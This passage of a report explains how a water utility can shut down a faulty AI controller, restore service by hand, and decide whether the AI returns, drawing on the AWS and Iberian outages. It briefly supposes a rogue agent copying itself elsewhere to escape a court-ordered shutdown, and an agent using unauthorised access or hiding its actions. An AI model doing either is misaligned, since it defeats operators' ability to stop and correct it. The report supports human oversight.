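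Colgan and colleagues find that if private companies won't act, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually issue an order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. The paper also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

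In a May 2026 emergency order, the US energy secretary authorised the grid operator PJM to have data centres run their backup generators as a last resort when rolling blackouts threaten, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*. The law behind the order lets the secretary require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. These all keep power flowing, so it is doubtful whether the same law could be used to cut off a single customer, such as a data centre.

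Better law would help only in some cases. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move to other computers faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that faster ways to shut down servers or data centres may help only a little if people notice an AI's growing power too late.

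An ordinary stop by the operator raises few of these problems. The utility knows which PLC the AI controls, owns it, and can turn the switch without anyone's permission. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the operator can block the connection at the waterworks, which protects the pump from the model even if the model keeps running.

A shared data centre houses many companies' computers, so if authorities cut its power to stop one firm's agent, a water utility running its AI system in the same building could lose that system without warning. Some of the utility's drills should therefore begin with the AI already unavailable.

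## Restoring service and deciding whether the AI returns

After an operator switches off a faulty AI, the water utility has to restore supply, and it may also want to use the AI again. Staff can restore supply within hours if the fallback works. Finding out why the AI failed, fixing it and testing the fix may take weeks, and the utility may then decide not to use it again.

A water utility must be able to restore service without the AI. If the pumping stations cannot run without it, managers will have to switch it back on before anyone knows what went wrong. Other dependencies on the AI can be easy to miss. For example, it may manage the system that stores the recovery plan, or keep the only current list of on-call technicians. Staff can look for such dependencies by checking what each step of the plan needs, then carrying out the whole plan once with the AI and its supplier's servers disconnected.

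### The recovery sequence

The table gives a possible sequence for the water utility. The times are examples, and each person named needs a deputy.

| Step | Finished when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stabilise the plant | Tank level, pressure and chlorine have stayed within safe limits for 30 minutes | Shift operator |
| 2. Establish its true condition | Staff have checked everything the AI could affect, using readings independent of it | Duty engineer |
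| 3. Preserve the logs | A copy exists that neither the AI nor its supplier can change | Control systems engineer |
| 4. Return to a known good state | The settings match the record and each pump passes a test run | Duty engineer |
| 5. Run on the fallback | The plant has got through 24 hours, including an evening peak | Operations manager |
| 6. Clear the backlog | No urgent job is waiting and the routine queue is back to normal | Operations manager |
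| 7. Readmit the AI in stages | Each stage has met its own criteria | The manager whom the owner has named for restarts |

Staff can stabilise the plant without repairing everything. Running the pumps at a steady 70% may leave one street with low pressure, but it gives them time to find out what else is wrong.

The control screen may be misleading if the AI supplied some of its readings. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output by other means, such as their own senses or vibration, temperature and voltage readings. At a pumping station, a technician can feel whether the motor is running, read the gauge on the pipe and measure the depth of the tank with a tape.

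Staff should copy the logs before they restore old settings, because restoring can overwrite the evidence. Stabilising the plant should never wait for this.

The newest backup may not be a good one. If the AI began making bad changes on Monday and staff noticed on Thursday, Wednesday's backup contains them. A much older backup may not work with a pump the utility has installed since. The record of the known good state therefore needs to describe the equipment that state fits.

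### Clearing the backlog in the right order

Suppose a city switches off the AI that answers its non-emergency line, and 1,200 requests pile up before staff can take over. The staff can handle 100 requests an hour. Dividing 1,200 by 100 suggests that they need 12 hours, but 70 new requests also arrive every hour. The backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour, so clearing it takes

1,200 ÷ (100 − 70) = 40 hours.

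Small changes in staff capacity greatly affect how long it takes to clear the backlog. Staff who can handle 120 requests an hour finish in 24 hours. If tiredness or sickness cuts that to 80, they need 120 hours, and at 70 they never catch up.

Suppose that 150 of the waiting requests are urgent, such as a smell of gas, and that 10 of the 70 new ones each hour are also urgent. If staff answer in order of arrival, an urgent request at the back of the queue waits 12 hours. If they take urgent requests first, they clear the urgent backlog in 150 ÷ (100 − 10) hours, or 100 minutes. The last routine request in the original queue then waits 13 hours and 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, which seems an acceptable delay.

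Somebody has to sort the requests first, and it isn't safe to rely on the faulty AI's priority labels. Sorting also identifies duplicates and requests that no longer matter. If staff can close 300 such requests, the remaining 900 take 30 hours.

### Why restarting everything at once can fail

An electric motor draws much more current while it starts than while it runs. Suppose a station has four pumps that each draw 100 amps when running and 600 when starting, and its supply trips at 1,200 amps. Starting all four together would draw 2,400 amps and cut the power again. If staff start them one at a time, the highest draw is 900 amps, when three are running and the fourth is starting.

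Computers can fail in a similar way. Suppose 2,000 devices reconnect to a server that handles 100 requests a minute, and each device sends a new request if its last one expires after five minutes. The server answers the first 500 in time. After that, it stays fully busy but connects no more devices, because each request expires before the server reaches it and the new one joins the back of the queue. If engineers admit 400 devices at a time, each group finishes in four minutes and all 2,000 are connected after 20.

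After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo returned its parked cars to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. A utility can also restart its stations in groups, and should wait for the readings to settle after each group. Otherwise staff may respond to a problem that the previous restart has already solved.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to businesses and public bodies, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours at its data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a flaw in conventional automation and does not list AI as a cause. The case is useful because automated systems interfered with one another and most of the outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault.

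Many AWS services rely on a database called DynamoDB. One program planned where to send traffic for the database, and three copies of a second program updated the database's internet address to match. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database without an address. None of the programs could repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

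| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The database's address disappears |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers find the source of the problem |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes repair internal tools that engineers need for the recovery |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address, and a system that manages AWS's physical servers tries to reconnect to them |
| 4:14 a.m. | That system has become overloaded, so engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of it |
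| 5:28 a.m. | It has reconnected to every server, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic function that is taking healthy equipment out of service |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to lift the limits on incoming work |
| 2:09 p.m. | They switch the automatic function back on |
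| 2:20 p.m. | The main recovery is complete |

The database was back after two hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the total. Reconnection then failed as it did in the example with 2,000 devices. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work. Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones.

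The outage had disabled some of the tools for repairing it. A utility would have the same problem if its technicians could not log in to a pump controller while the AI's supplier was offline.

Customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account check if the check failed to respond. Instead, the check returned wrong results, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A fallback at a waterworks could have the same weakness. If the PLC takes over only when the AI's signal disappears, the AI will stay in control even while it sends nonsense.

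### How Spain and Portugal got their power back

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, most of them related to voltage control, and does not list AI among them.

Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, but a few have "black-start" capability and can start without it. Operators start these plants, connect nearby customers to form small "islands" of working grid, and then join the islands together. The timeline combines the accounts of ENTSO-E (2025) and the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

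| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:43 to 12:44 p.m. | Power from France reaches the first Spanish substation |
| 1:04 p.m. | The link with Morocco is live again |
| By about 1:30 p.m. | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 6:36 p.m. | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
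| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 4 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 7 a.m. | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes two strategies for restoring power. Spain could start with power from its neighbours, while Portugal had to start with its own plants because its only connection is to Spain. Each country later had to use the other method as well. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, black starts (restarting plants without outside power) failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. A fallback can fail when staff need it, so a waterworks should have a second way to fill the tank, such as a portable generator or a connection to the next town.

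The last two rows are three hours apart. Every Spanish substation had power at about 4 a.m., but some customers were still waiting for it. A water utility should likewise count its service as restored only when water of the right quality reaches the taps, which may be hours after the pumps restart.

Communication failures also slowed the recovery. Power Magazine reports that voice systems failed at local network companies and power plants, although transmission operators' systems kept working. Control rooms cannot coordinate a recovery with companies and plants they cannot reach. The panel recommends backup voice and data links that last at least 24 hours and do not rely on public networks. A small utility could manage with radios and a written rule for what each station does if it loses contact.

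Renewable generators that nobody could control made some islands unstable, so the panel wants clear rules for reconnecting small solar installations after a blackout. An AI controller that restarts itself when the power returns could cause similar trouble by issuing commands while staff are still assessing the plant's condition, so it should stay off until someone approves its return.

The panel also recommends realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, though its recommendations are not binding. That may be often enough to test a power plant, but operators could forget a great deal between training sessions.

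### Keeping people able to run the plant

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely controls the process by hand becomes slower and less accurate. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than routine control.

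The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing, but Bainbridge pointed out that people struggle to pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant may do well only because they learned their skills by hand, which their successors will not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need people least often, may need the most investment in training.

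Recent evidence from medicine supports part of this argument. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study only compared the two periods, other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain some of the drop.

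Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual flying skills had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This suggests that waterworks operators should practise diagnosing faults as well as operating the controls.

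Practice can slow the decline in skill. In a 2014 experiment by Kluge and Frank, people learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant and came back later for a test. Those who practised in between retained more of the skill than those who had no refresher. No one seems to have taken comparable measurements of operators at waterworks that use AI, so each utility has to collect its own.

Europe has no common requirement for simulator training or certification of grid operators, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation.

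A utility can use its time budget to work out how often its operators need to practise the handover. The budget leaves 14 minutes for the handover when the tank fills fastest, or 12 if the utility wants 2 minutes in reserve. Suppose drills show that an operator needs 9 minutes just after practising, and one more minute for each month without practice. The handover would take 12 minutes after three months, so no operator should go longer than that without practice.

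Operators miss sessions because of holidays and illness, so the utility should schedule one for each operator every six weeks. An operator who misses one then goes 12 weeks between sessions, which is just within the limit. Eight operators need about 70 sessions a year. If each session lasts two hours and a colleague watches the rest of the plant, paying both people $50 an hour costs about $14,000 a year. The utility should subtract this from what the AI saves.

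The sessions can take place at whichever station is running without the AI that week. The operator should control the pump by hand, since watching the PLC follow its old rule does not count as practice. Some sessions should include a covered level gauge or a fault planted by a colleague. Refilling an almost empty tank is too risky to practise on a real town's supply, so operators should practise it in a simulator. If the recorded times increase by more than a minute a month, the sessions need to be more frequent.

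### When the AI may return

AWS treated two of its automated systems differently after the outage. It switched the function that had removed healthy equipment back on after about four and a half hours. That function had reacted to misleading checks on new servers, which became reliable again once the servers' network settings were up to date. AWS also plans to limit how much capacity the function can remove. The programs that had deleted the database's address were themselves flawed, so AWS disabled them worldwide until it could fix the flaw and add protections.

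If a broken gauge gave the AI false readings, repairing the gauge and adding a second one may be enough before the AI returns to service. If the AI made a dangerous choice from correct readings, it should stay out of service until the supplier has found the cause and shown that the fix works.

Before the AI returns, the named manager should be able to confirm all of the following:

- Engineers can explain the failure and reproduce it in a simulator.
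- The new version handles the same situation correctly, including slightly changed versions of it.
- The fallback has worked since the shutdown, and staff have repaired whatever went wrong with it.
- The urgent backlog is gone, and enough rested staff are on duty to watch the AI.

If nobody can reproduce the fault, its failure to recur is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the fault used to appear at random about once every 20 days, then by the rule of three the AI would have to run alongside operators for about 60 days without the fault before the utility could be fairly confident that the fix had helped. A rarer fault would require a much longer trial.

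The AI then repeats the last two stages of testing. It should move from one station to the next based on results, with no fixed date for full control. Any unexplained command sends it back a stage.

The backlog will create pressure to skip some of this. If the AI on the city's non-emergency line can handle 60 requests an hour, bringing it back would cut the time to clear 1,200 requests from 40 hours to about 13. Callers would benefit, but the AI would return when staff are busiest and have the least time to notice its mistakes. A compromise is to let it handle one simple kind of request, such as reports of missed rubbish collections, while staff handle the rest.

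Keeping an AI out of service for too long also does harm. Operators who have run 12 stations by hand for a week are tired and make mistakes, and leaks that the AI would have found early may cause damage. The utility should therefore set a date for deciding whether the AI returns, so that it does not stay off merely because nobody wants to approve its return.

### The incident review

The Iberian investigation is a good model for organising a review. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel. The panel published the facts in October 2025, and the causes and its recommendations in March 2026. It left questions of liability to national authorities, which probably makes people more willing to give evidence. A small utility could ask an engineer from a neighbouring town to lead its review. It can't wait almost 11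 months to decide whether to bring back its AI, but it could aim for an agreed account of the facts within two weeks.

The panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and power companies, which slowed its work. Some data was still missing when it published the facts. It now recommends that companies be able to supply standard data within 24 hours of a major event. A utility's contract should set a similar deadline for the AI's supplier to provide data.

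The review should reconstruct these things, minute by minute:

- what the AI read, recommended and did, and which version of the model and instructions it was using
- what the plant actually did, according to instruments the AI could not change
- what the operators saw on their screens, what they did, and how busy they were
- which independent limits acted, and which should have acted but did not
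- how long detection, the decision and the handover each took

All the clocks have to agree. ENTSO-E's first chronology labelled its times as Central European Time, but its later reports label the same time, 12:33, as summer time, which is an hour different. A reader who combined the first chronology with another company's log could easily put events in the wrong order.

EPRI points out that the published reports on the blackout do not document which decision tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in the findings, paid for EPRI's review, but the missing information still matters for judging whether better tools would have helped.

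Residents need to hear first whether the water is safe and when normal service will return. The utility should report the failure to the regulator and the AI's supplier without waiting until it knows the cause. It should also directly contact anyone the failure may have harmed. Afterwards, it should publish what happened and what it has changed. AWS does this after major outages and keeps its *Post-Event Summaries* public for at least five years.

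The findings then determine how much authority the AI gets back:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A faulty input misled the AI, and staff have fixed it | Return in stages to its former authority |
| The AI fails in one kind of situation that engineers can define and detect | Return without authority in that situation |
| Nobody can explain the failure | Advice only |
| An agent used access that nobody gave it, or hid what it did | Removal from control, and the full series of tests before any return |
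| The same serious fault comes back after a fix | Permanent removal |
| The supplier withholds the evidence needed to find the cause | Permanent removal |
| The fallback did the job about as well | Permanent removal |

The time spent on the fallback is a rare chance to measure what the AI is worth. If the pumps used $4,000 more electricity in six weeks without it, the AI saves about $35,000 a year. The costs of licences, testing and manual practice may take up most of that saving.

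If the utility permanently retires the AI, staff should delete its accounts, close its network connections and remove its forecasts from the maintenance schedule. Otherwise the utility will still be exposed to some of the AI's risks without getting its benefits.
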